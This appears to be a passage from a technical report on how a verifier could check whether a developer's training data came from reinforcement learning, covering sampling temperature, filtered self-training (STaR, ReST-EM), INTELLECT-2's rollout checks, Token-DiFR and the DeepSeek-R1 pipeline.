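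Other recipes change the temperature during a run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used temperature 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 0.7 in the second, where higher values made the output incoherent. *GLM-4.5* (2025) raised the temperature whenever the average reward stopped improving, to keep the attempts varied. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) compares fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, a gradual rise from 0.9 to 1.5, and a method that adapts the temperature during training. When the temperature changes during a run, the transcript has to record it for each step instead of declaring a single value.

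Even one prompt can have rollouts at several temperatures, an approach studied in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025). In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each prompt's rollouts into a low-temperature and a high-temperature group and use the difference in reward between the groups as a training signal. Their algorithm requires a group label for each rollout, so an honest Prover would have a record of those labels.

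*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a small additional policy that chooses a new temperature for every token. If the Verifier accepted any list of temperatures, a dishonest Prover could make an external text appear to fit the checkpoint by declaring a temperature near zero wherever the text used the most probable token and higher temperatures elsewhere. The Prover would therefore have to commit to the temperature policy's weights too, so that the Verifier could check the declared temperatures against them.

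### Unknown settings and what they cost

A Prover who hides reinforcement learning by claiming to have bought the data will not declare any sampling settings. The Verifier then has to estimate them or try many possibilities.

Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, finds the temperature at which a given model would have been most likely to produce a text. At this temperature, the text's total surprisal equals the total expected from the model, with both calculated from the model's probabilities before temperature scaling. In tests on 200-token texts generated at temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4, the estimates for most models were close to the true values, except at very low and very high temperatures. Different very low temperatures produce the same text, so the text can't be used to distinguish them.

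The Verifier can also estimate the truncation setting. For each token in a sample, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens that the checkpoint ranked higher. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, this sum is always below 0.9, so the largest sum over thousands of tokens shows roughly where the limit was. For top-k sampling, the Verifier uses the rank of the lowest-ranked token instead. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) shows that such limits can be recovered even from a system's outputs alone. A few external samples in the segment would make the maximum unreliable, so the Verifier should look for the point above which values become sharply less frequent.

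Estimating the temperature from the sample under test can make the standardised score useless for identifying the source. Mikhaylovskiy's condition makes observed and expected surprisal equal, so the score at the fitted temperature is exactly zero for any text, whoever wrote it. In the three-token example, the outside source uses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The checkpoint at temperature 2.2 would use them with probabilities of about 0.505, 0.286 and 0.209. On average, 400 tokens from the outside source would provide only 0.2 nats of evidence that the checkpoint had not generated them at temperature 2.2, although the same text scored +9.1 when the Verifier knew that the temperature was 1.

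Limiting the temperature range helps, and the Verifier can do so because the recipes above do not go near 2.2. If the Verifier accepts a sample that fits any temperature between 0.5 and 1.5, the false-alarm rate for the outside source is about 19 per cent at 400 tokens and about 0.2 per cent at 1,000 tokens. With a known temperature of 1, the rate at 400 tokens is less than one in a million.

A likelihood ratio loses much less power if the Verifier knows the outside source. For any one setting, external text has at most a 1/R chance of reaching a ratio of R in favour of the checkpoint. A Verifier who tries 37 settings and keeps the highest ratio has 37 chances of a false alarm, so limiting the overall false-alarm rate to 1 per cent requires a ratio of 3,700 instead of 100. This raises the threshold by ln 37, or 3.6 nats, which about 42 more tokens from the checkpoint at temperature 1 would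 offset in the example.

In a related experiment, Dubois and colleagues averaged the next-token probabilities over their 37 settings inside Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. This improved both detectors slightly in most cases, but they still failed with repetition penalties and temperatures above 1.

If the rollouts in a segment share one temperature, the Verifier can recover much of the lost power by estimating that temperature from the whole segment. Near temperature 1, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/(σ√n), which in the example is 0.07 for one 400-token sample and 0.002 for 1,000 such samples. The Verifier could estimate the temperature from half of the samples and use that estimate to test the other half. External data might still have an average score close to zero, but its scores would be more spread out if the texts came from many authors.

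Using the base model Qwen3-14B, Mikhaylovskiy found average fitted temperatures between 0.92 and 1.10 for nine collections, including Wikipedia articles, poems, jokes and Python code. An estimate near 1 is therefore poor evidence that a base model wrote the data. In some cases, fine-tuned models, especially reasoning models, consistently overestimated the temperature of text by other models, which Mikhaylovskiy attributes to their narrower probability distributions. External data might therefore have an implausibly high fitted temperature under such a checkpoint.

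## STaR and ReST-EM: what filtering does to the evidence

Temperature and truncation change a model's probabilities before it generates text. Developers can also generate many outputs and train only on the good ones. The model did generate the outputs they keep, but these may not be typical, so a test calibrated on typical samples could reject them. This effect is small for long outputs that the developer accepts or rejects as a whole.

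### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, taught a model to reason step by step using only a handful of worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The developer puts the worked examples (ten, for instance) in front of each problem, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program keeps the outputs that end in the correct answer.
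3. For each problem the model got wrong, the developer adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and the model tries again. The program keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, then uses the new model to generate the next round's outputs.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, reached 72.5 per cent on a test of commonsense questions when trained with STaR, against 60 per cent when trained to give answers without reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73 per cent when it was also trained to answer without reasoning. On school mathematics problems, GPT-J's accuracy rose only from 5.8 to 10.7 per cent.

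STaR uses greedy decoding, so the model produces one output per prompt. Filtering these outputs makes no difference to the likelihood test, because every token in a kept output should still be the checkpoint's most probable one, apart from small numerical differences.

### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used random sampling and much larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Their method, ReST-EM, works as follows:

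1. The model writes 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem, at temperature 0.7 with top-k sampling at 40.
2. A program checks the mathematical answers against the known ones and runs the code on test cases.
3. The developer keeps at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on these solutions and uses the result to generate the next set.

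Accuracy on the mathematics test rose by 5.9 percentage points for PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones, even when Singh and colleagues used one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so questions. Repeating the loop also helped, with PaLM 2-L reaching 41.9 per cent after three rounds, compared with 40.3 per cent after a single round with three times as many solutions. But on the programming problems, a second round made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted to the small training set.

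### Recent uses, and which checkpoint to score with

Developers still use filtered self-training, often to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists repeated fine-tuning on a model's own data as one of two main ways to build datasets for this stage. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains a computer-operating agent on verified records of successful sessions before a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) adds self-generated data at an even earlier stage.

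The method can also produce large gains without a later stage. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, had the small model Qwen3 4B attempt 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains and trained it on its valid plans. After five rounds, it solved about three times as many tasks as before in two domains and five times as many in the third.

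Even after filtering, a model's own outputs are sometimes worse training data than those of other models. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each of a set of number puzzles. Training it on the correct ones gave 55 per cent accuracy, while training it on correct answers from two other models gave 60 and 62 per cent.

STaR, ReST-EM and *CUA-Master* restart from the same base model in every round, which complicates the choice of checkpoint. From the second round on, the finished model from the previous round generates the new samples, but the last checkpoint before training is the base model. A Verifier who tests the samples against that checkpoint could wrongly reject them.

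If the Verifier has the correct checkpoint, ReST-EM data is easier to test than data from ordinary reinforcement learning, because one fixed set of weights generates a whole round's data and the Verifier doesn't have to allow for drift. *CUA-Master* and Corrêa and colleagues also carry data over from earlier rounds, so the transcript needs to record which round each sample came from. If it doesn't, the Verifier can try every round's model but must use a stricter threshold. Trying five candidate models would add ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, to the threshold for the log-likelihood ratio.

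### The acceptance-rate bound

Let a be the probability that an output passes the filter. Let E be any event that has probability d under the unfiltered model, such as a score outside the Verifier's accepted range. Among the kept outputs, the probability of E is

P(E | kept) = P(E and kept) / P(kept) ≤ d / a

The inequality holds because "E and kept" cannot be more probable than E alone. This is true even if the filter depends on correctness, length, style or the likelihood score itself.

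If a test misses one genuine sample in a million and the developer keeps 1 output in 16, the miss rate among the kept samples is at most 16 in a million. The rate reaches that bound only if the filter keeps every output the test would miss. If passing the filter is independent of the score, the miss rate stays at one in a million.

The same reasoning limits the number of misses in a whole run. In one round of ReST-EM on 7,500 mathematics problems, the model writes 240,000 solutions. At a miss rate of one in a million, the expected number of misses is 0.24 before filtering, and it can't be higher afterward because a filter only removes samples.

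*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the distribution changes when a developer keeps every output above a reward threshold. If the model produces such an acceptable output with probability a, filtering multiplies the probability of each acceptable output by 1/a and sets the probability of every other output to zero. Acceptable outputs therefore keep their relative probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is ln(1/a), which is 2.77 nats for a = 1/16.

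### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the developer generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the kept output has a property E, at least one of the n outputs had it, so the probability that the kept output has E is at most n × d. For n = 16, this gives the same limit of 16 in a million.

The average change is smaller than for a threshold that passes 1 output in 16. Let v be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than the selected one. For a single random output, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × vⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of this density is

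log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, which is lower than 2.77 because the best of 16 outputs is sometimes a mediocre one that a threshold would exclude.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the developer draws. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice, as with long solutions.

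These quantities are small compared with the evidence in a long sample. In the earlier three-token example, text from the checkpoint provides an average of 0.085 nats of evidence per token against the outside source, or about 34 nats over 400 tokens. The 2.77 nats from a 1-in-16 filter equal the evidence in about 33 tokens, and the 1.84 nats from best-of-16 selection equal the evidence in about 22.

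### Where the bound weakens

A test with a miss rate of 1 per cent could miss up to 16 per cent of samples after a 1-in-16 filter. To guarantee 1 per cent after filtering, the Verifier would need a miss rate of 1 in 1,600 before it, which means widening the accepted range of the standardised score from ±2.58 to ±3.42. The wider range lets in more external text, and for short samples the cost is high:

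| Tokens in the sample | False alarms with ±2.58 | False alarms with ±3.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 100 | 4 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 400 | Less than one in a million | Less than one in a million |

At 400 tokens, the Verifier could even accept scores between −5 and 5. The test would then miss fewer than one genuine sample in a million, and its false-alarm rate for this outside source would be about 0.02 per cent.

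Very low acceptance rates weaken the bound at any length. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its correct solutions could be up to 1,000 times more likely to fail the test than its ordinary output. A dishonest Prover could also filter on the score. About 1 in 100 genuine outputs falls outside a range of ±2.58, so the Prover could generate 100 outputs per prompt and train on the one that looks external. With a range of ±5 and 400 tokens, this would take more than a million attempts per training sample.

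A Prover could go further and try to make the kept outputs fully imitate another source. Rejection sampling does this by accepting each output with a probability proportional to its likelihood under the target source divided by its likelihood under the model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that the accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly if this ratio has a known upper limit. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) shows that the number of attempts needed for a good approximation grows with the ratio. In the three-token example, a typical 50-token text from the outside source is about 100 times more likely under that source than under the checkpoint, so imitation takes relatively few attempts. For 400 tokens the ratio is about 10¹⁶, so imitation would take too many attempts to be feasible.

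Filtering affects pooled tests more than tests of single samples. The average score of 1,000 unfiltered samples should be very close to zero, but if the developer kept only the 1 in 16 with the lowest scores, the average would be about −2. A correctness filter would probably cause a much smaller shift, since it selects on the score only indirectly, but even a shift of 0.1 would be enough to make a pooled test reject genuine data. The bound doesn't help here, because the factor it permits grows to 16¹⁰⁰⁰ over 1,000 separate selections.

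If the Prover declares the filter, the Verifier can have the checkpoint answer the same prompts again, apply the same filter, and compare the scores of the answers that pass with those of the training samples. It would be better if the Prover also committed to the rejected outputs, because the Verifier could then test the unfiltered set and check separately that the Prover applied the declared filter.

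Selection within an output can remove the guarantee. In blockwise best-of-n, the developer generates several versions of the next few tokens, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the limit on the divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. A 400-token output with a best-of-16 choice every 20 tokens has 20 blocks and a limit of about 37 nats, slightly more than the 34 nats of evidence in the example. The real divergence may be far lower, but the Verifier can no longer rule out that selection has cancelled the evidence. Expert iteration, an earlier method related to ReST-EM, uses this kind of step-by-step search to produce its training data.

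Checking token ranks still works no matter how the developer filtered the samples. ReST-EM samples only from the 40 most probable tokens, so a token ranked 41st or lower has probability zero, and filtering cannot raise it. Apart from numerical differences, such a token shows that the checkpoint did not write the text under the declared settings.

### Rationalisation and the deleted hint

Rationalisation in STaR causes a different problem, because the prompt in the training data is not the one the model saw. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct in the list of choices as a hint. The model writes an explanation that leads to this answer. The developer then deletes the mark, so the training example looks as if the model found the answer unaided.

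If the hint only restricted the model to reasoning that ends in the correct answer, it would work like a filter whose acceptance rate is the probability that the model reaches that answer without help. For a problem the model would get right 2 per cent of the time, the bound would be a factor of 50, or 3.9 nats. With a real hint, the model may reason backwards from the answer or use phrases it would otherwise hardly ever write, and the acceptance-rate bound does not cover such changes.

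As with other missing prompts, the remedy is to score each sample in its original context. For STaR, a Verifier who knows the fixed hint format can restore the hint fairly easily, because the training sample already contains the correct answer. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, the model criticises and rewrites an earlier attempt, so the Verifier would also need that attempt to score the revised answer.

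Rationalised examples made up about a tenth of the data in the final commonsense run and less than 2 per cent in the school mathematics run. Singh and colleagues left rationalisation out of ReST-EM because in early experiments it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

### Does filtered self-training count as reinforcement learning?

A rule that restricts reinforcement learning would need to settle whether it covers these methods, and researchers classify them differently.

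The mathematics supports including them. If correct outputs receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the basic reinforcement learning update described earlier reduces to fine-tuning on the correct outputs. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to this procedure. Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the current model's valid outputs moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, would with this kind of reward.

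Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that this bound gets looser as the model moves away from the version that generated the data. Generating new data in each round tightens the bound again.

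Fine-tuning on filtered samples can also give results similar to those of established reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested RAFT, which generates several answers per problem and fine-tunes the current model on the correct ones. The paper calls RAFT "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for this stage of training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 23.6 per cent on three mathematics tests before training and 52.3 per cent after RAFT. It averaged 52.5 per cent with PPO and 56.3 per cent with GRPO, both established algorithms, and 56.1 per cent with a version of RAFT that adds importance ratios and limits their size.

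Other researchers classify methods by their training objective. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, states that fitting a model to recorded actions "remains supervised learning even when the policy collected them". *Deep Research* and *CUA-Master* also treat self-training as supervised fine-tuning and use the term "reinforcement learning" only for a later stage.

Singh and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest model, while ReST-EM samples from a fixed one for a whole round. In filtered self-training, the model also learns nothing directly from failures. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), this keeps the model close to the one that supplied the data and limits progress until the developer samples again. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly became less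 varied and GRPO overtook it.

The training objective is a poor way for a regulator to distinguish between methods, because a developer could rename one method as the other. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that the source of the samples and their weights together determine what a model learns from weighted fine-tuning, so two runs with the same loss formula can train a model toward different behaviour. A rule could instead cover any training on a model's own outputs that the developer selected or weighted by a score. To enforce it, a Verifier would need the discarded outputs or the scoring records as well as the likelihood test.

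Anyone writing such a rule would have to decide whose selection counts. Corrêa and colleagues describe users who publish the outputs they like, which a developer then collects from the web to train the next model. They argue that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody wrote down, and that this reward could conflict with the developer's safety training. A rule limited to selection by the developer would not cover this case, while a broader one could apply to developers who never meant to use reinforcement learning.

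## INTELLECT-2: checking that rollouts came from the current model

In 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that trains models across many separate computers, used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The rollouts came from untrusted outside contributors, so the company had to check during the run that the right model was generating them. Its checks resemble the likelihood test, but they also use evidence that a developer hiding reinforcement learning would not supply.

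### How the run worked

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which contributors' computers download recent weights and generate rollouts. Prime Intellect's validators check the rollouts, and a trusted cluster trains on those that pass and sends out new weights. Each round used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 mathematics or programming problems. Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them.

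A contributor could save work by running a smaller model, stopping answers early or choosing easy problems. To prevent contributors from choosing their own problems, the system assigned them using a random seed computed from the contributor's address, the round and the number of earlier submissions. If a file failed a check, the system rejected it, penalised the contributor and removed them from the pool.

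### TOPLOC's fingerprints

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, turn some of these numbers into a fingerprint:

1. For every 32 tokens generated, the contributor's software takes the 128 largest activation values from the last layer, together with their positions.
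2. It encodes them as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes and sends this with the text.
3. The validator runs the assigned model over the finished text and computes the activations again.
4. The validator compares the two sets of values, allowing for small differences between types of hardware.

Computers store floating-point numbers as an exponent, which gives the rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the remaining digits. For 16-bit numbers, the recommended limits are 38 mismatched exponents, a mean mantissa difference of 10 and a median mantissa difference of 8.

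The fingerprints for a 10,000-token rollout take up about 81 kilobytes, and Jaghouar and colleagues found that producing them slowed generation by about 1 per cent. Checking is much faster than generating because the validator can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. The validators also checked only a random sample of the submissions, and usually finished within a minute.

Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests, which covered changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision. But Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to catch small changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect. INTELLECT-2 used a very low learning rate, so its fingerprints may not have distinguished the current weights from those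 of the previous round.

More seriously, a valid fingerprint doesn't show what generated the text. A contributor could have a small model write an answer, run the assigned model over it once, and submit a correct fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof that someone can reconstruct the computation, not that the model produced the text by sampling. Fingerprints also wouldn't help a Verifier decide where training data came from, because a Prover could run a checkpoint over a published novel and get a valid fingerprint for every page.

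### Checks on token probabilities and endings

INTELLECT-2 had another check for text from a smaller model, which is close to a likelihood test. The validator looked at the probability the assigned model gave each token in the rollout. In genuine rollouts, most of these probabilities are close to 1. When a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, because the smaller model sometimes picks tokens that the larger one would almost never choose. Jaghouar and colleagues give no threshold or error rate for this check.

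The validator also required each rollout either to reach the maximum length or to finish with an end token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This catches contributors who cut answers short, but it can also reject honest work. If a long answer contains five places where the model gives the end token a probability of 1 per cent, about 5 per cent of honest rollouts would stop at one of them and fail the check. A Verifier using the standardised score could avoid this problem by treating the end token like any other token.

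### Later systems

Prime Intellect kept and extended the checks in its next distributed project, which generated four million reasoning samples but did not train a model. The company acknowledged in the launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), that the original TOPLOC could not detect a contributor who fed arbitrary text through the model. A second version fixed the random numbers used in sampling so that a validator could repeat the draws.

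Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 penalties during the run, which it counts as a false-positive rate of 0.000925 per cent. A false positive here means rejecting text that the assigned model did write, which corresponds to a miss in the likelihood test. The low rate suggests that ordinary hardware differences seldom caused wrongful rejections. The announcement doesn't estimate how much cheating went undetected. Checking a sample took a median of one twenty-fifth of the compute needed to generate it again.

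The next model in the series had much less need for such checks. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a single cluster of 512 chips, without rollouts from outside contributors. Other projects, such as Templar Research's *grail-v0*, still use outside contributors. In *grail-v0*, validators check the contributors' rollouts before a central trainer uses them.

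### The Prover's incentives are reversed

INTELLECT-2 contributors earned a reward only for accepted rollouts, so they had a reason to supply fingerprints and use the sampling software the project required. If a validator's checks on a file were inconclusive, the validator could reject the file and wait for another contributor to replace it.

A Prover who hides reinforcement learning has the opposite incentive and would hand over only the text and the checkpoints. Missing fingerprints and seeds would not be suspicious, since an honest developer who bought the data would not have them either. The Verifier also can't treat doubtful cases as violations, because falsely accusing a developer would do far more harm than wrongly rejecting a file.

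A Prover who has declared reinforcement learning is in much the same position as an INTELLECT-2 contributor, and would benefit from recording the seeds.

### Token-DiFR: repeating the random draws

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check of this kind called Token-DiFR. It relies on the way many programs sample tokens. The model gives each token i a raw score ℓᵢ, and the program adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T. It then chooses the token with the highest total:

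chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its probability at temperature T. A seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone who has the seed, the weights and the prompt can work out which token should have won at each position. The Token-DiFR score is that token's total minus the total of the token in the text, so it is zero when the two tokens are the same.

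In the earlier three-token example, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as raw scores: −0.357 for A, −1.609 for B and −2.303 for C. With a temperature of 1 and random numbers of 0.10, 1.36 and 0.40 from the seed, the totals are −0.257, −0.249 and −1.903, so B is chosen by a small margin. If the text contains A, the Token-DiFR score is only 0.008, which a rounding difference between two computers could explain. If the text contains C, the score is 1.654, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

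Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, generating up to 512 tokens for each. They changed one thing at a time, then scored the text with the original settings and seed. For two of the models, the table shows the share of tokens that matched the expected draw and the average surprisal in nats.

| What differed during generation | Llama 3.1 8B, matching tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, surprisal | Qwen3-30B-A3B, matching tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, surprisal |
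|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Older type of chip | 99% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.27 |
| Different inference software | 99% | 0.51 | 95% | 0.27 |
| Seed | 76% | 0.51 | 85% | 0.27 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 92% | 0.56 | 93% | 0.30 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 97% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.29 |

With a different seed, the match rate fell sharply while the average surprisal hardly changed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, Token-DiFR detected a wrong seed with an AUROC of 0.9999 from 100 tokens and the 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. The small temperature change was much harder to detect on this model when the honest comparison runs came from several kinds of hardware. The AUROC was then only 0.77, even from 10,000 tokens.

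The seed would also help a Verifier work out the false-alarm rate, which the likelihood test can't determine in advance. If somebody fixes the seed without knowing the text x, the probability that the checkpoint would generate exactly x with that seed is p(x | c) regardless of who wrote x, so the Verifier can calculate it without knowing anything about the outside source.

The effect is large even for short samples. In the three-token example, text from the outside source would match the expected draw at about 43 per cent of positions. If the Verifier accepted a 50-token sample when at least 45 tokens matched, it would accept fewer than one in 100 billion samples from the outside source, compared with 29 per cent using the standardised score. If numerical differences changed 2 per cent of the draws in genuine rollouts, it would wrongly reject about 1 in 2,000 of them.

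This works only if the Prover can't choose the seed after seeing the text. Otherwise, a Prover could pass off external text as on-policy by trying seeds until one matched. That would be infeasible for a long text with a single seed, but easy with a new seed for every token. A regulator could prevent it by computing the seeds from a fixed rule, as INTELLECT-2 did to assign problems. Memorised text, such as the software licence in the earlier example, would still be uninformative because it would match under most seeds.

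### Why a Verifier without the seed needs the likelihood test

Without the seed, the Verifier can't tell which token the checkpoint should have sampled at each position. It can check only whether the tokens occur about as often as the checkpoint's probabilities imply, which is what the likelihood test does. Trying every possible seed might work if the Prover's software chose seeds from a small range, but a Prover could easily use a larger range.

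Greedy decoding is an exception because it involves no random draw. Karvonen and colleagues used it to audit five companies that offered access to Llama 3.1 8B, and a Verifier could check STaR's data the same way.

For other data, Karvonen and colleagues recommend falling back on average surprisal. It needed roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults, including quantisation, and a dishonest company could evade it. Reducing Qwen3-8B to 4 bits raised its average surprisal from 0.38 to 0.40 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 brought it down to 0.37, and detectors based on average surprisal then did little better than chance, though Token-DiFR still detected the change. The standardised score has the same weakness as average surprisal if the Prover can choose the declared temperature.

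### How much numerical noise matters

Two programs can run the same weights on the same text and give slightly different probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the computer is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and gave 80 different answers.

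Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them, and the two can compute different probabilities even for genuine on-policy data. Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from vLLM, their generation software, too unstable for training, so they recomputed them on the training cluster. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token through a different subnetwork, which changes the result much more than the rounding alone would.

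Most of the noise is too small to have much effect on a score summed over hundreds of tokens. In one version of their score, Karvonen and colleagues modelled numerical errors as random with a standard deviation of 0.08. If each token's surprisal had an independent error of that size in nats, the total error over 400 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 nats. In the three-token example, this would raise the standard deviation of the total surprisal only from 14.1 to 14.2 nats.

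Errors in a consistent direction would be more serious, but the measurements show little sign of them. Changing the chip or the software moved Llama's average surprisal by 0.01 nats, the same amount as changing only the seed did. If that shift were real, it would total 4 nats over 400 tokens. The standard deviation of Llama's surprisal was 0.92 nats per token, or about 18 nats over 400 tokens, so the standardised score would move by roughly 0.2 to 0.3. This hardly matters for one sample, but a test that pooled 1,000 samples would detect the shift and might wrongly reject genuine data.

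The probabilities of a few tokens differ far more than the rest. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in token probability between generation and training software, but a maximum of up to 1.0, the largest possible. If the generation software gave a token a probability close to 1 and the Verifier's software gave it one in a million, that token alone would add about 14 nats to the total surprisal, as much as the standard deviation for the 400-token sample in the example.

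The Verifier can limit this damage by capping each token's surprisal, at say 5 nats, and subtracting the expected value of the capped surprisal instead of the entropy. Genuine samples would still average zero, apart from numerical noise. Karvonen and colleagues also capped extreme scores, and found that a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

Their results also suggest how many apparent violations of a sampling limit a Verifier should tolerate. They sampled with top-k at 50 and top-p at 0.95. In honest output, about 1 token in 2,000 appeared to fall outside these limits for the two 8-billion-parameter models, and between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 400 for most runs of the mixture-of-experts model. A 400-token sample from the checkpoint would therefore usually contain no apparent violations or one, compared with about 32 expected in human writing.

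Developers can also remove the noise. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes changes to the low-level code in both programs that made them give exactly the same probability for every token. If a Prover has not done this, the Verifier can generate samples with the Prover's software, score them with its own, and measure the difference. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant during training, so the Verifier may not need to repeat this measurement for every checkpoint.

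### Rollouts from older weights

Drift in the weights is harder to correct for than numerical noise. INTELLECT-2's rollouts came from weights at least two rounds old, and each round contained eight updates, so the model went through at least 16 updates between generating a rollout and training on it. Using older weights let contributors keep working while new ones were sent out, which took 14 minutes on average. In tests on a smaller model, using weights up to four rounds old did not slow learning, so developers have little reason to avoid it.

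The last checkpoint before training on a rollout may therefore be the wrong one to score it with, even if the Prover saves checkpoints very often. INTELLECT-3's software also replaces the weights while rollouts are in progress, so the beginning and end of one long answer can come from different versions of the model, although the system discards rollouts that span too many versions. A Verifier would need a record of which version generated each part. Without one, it would have to try several recent checkpoints for each.

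## DeepSeek-R1: samples from an earlier, related or teacher model

INTELLECT-2 trained on rollouts from slightly older copies of itself. A developer can also train a model on text from a less closely related one, such as a model from an earlier stage of the same project or a separate teacher. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025, is a well-documented example. In one stage of its training, DeepSeek-AI used about 600,000 samples from a checkpoint that had gone through reinforcement learning to fine-tune the base model. The likelihood test should classify these samples as external because the base model did not generate them, although reinforcement learning shaped all of them.

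### The pipeline stage by stage

*DeepSeek-R1* describes several rounds of training that start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI calls the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Stage | Starting model | Result | Training samples | Source of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning | V3-Base | R1-Zero | About 5.3 million | The model in training |
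| Cold-start fine-tuning | V3-Base | Dev1 | Thousands | R1-Zero, with rewriting by people and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Dev1 | Dev2 | Not stated | The model in training |
| Second fine-tuning | V3-Base | Dev3 | About 600,000 on reasoning and 200,000 on other tasks | Dev2 for reasoning; DeepSeek-V3 and its training data for much of the rest |
| Final reinforcement learning | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 870,000 | The model in training |
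| Distillation | Six Qwen and Llama models | Six smaller reasoning models | The same 800,000 | As in the second fine-tuning |

The reinforcement learning totals are the number of training steps times 512 outputs per step, assuming the final stage kept this batch size.

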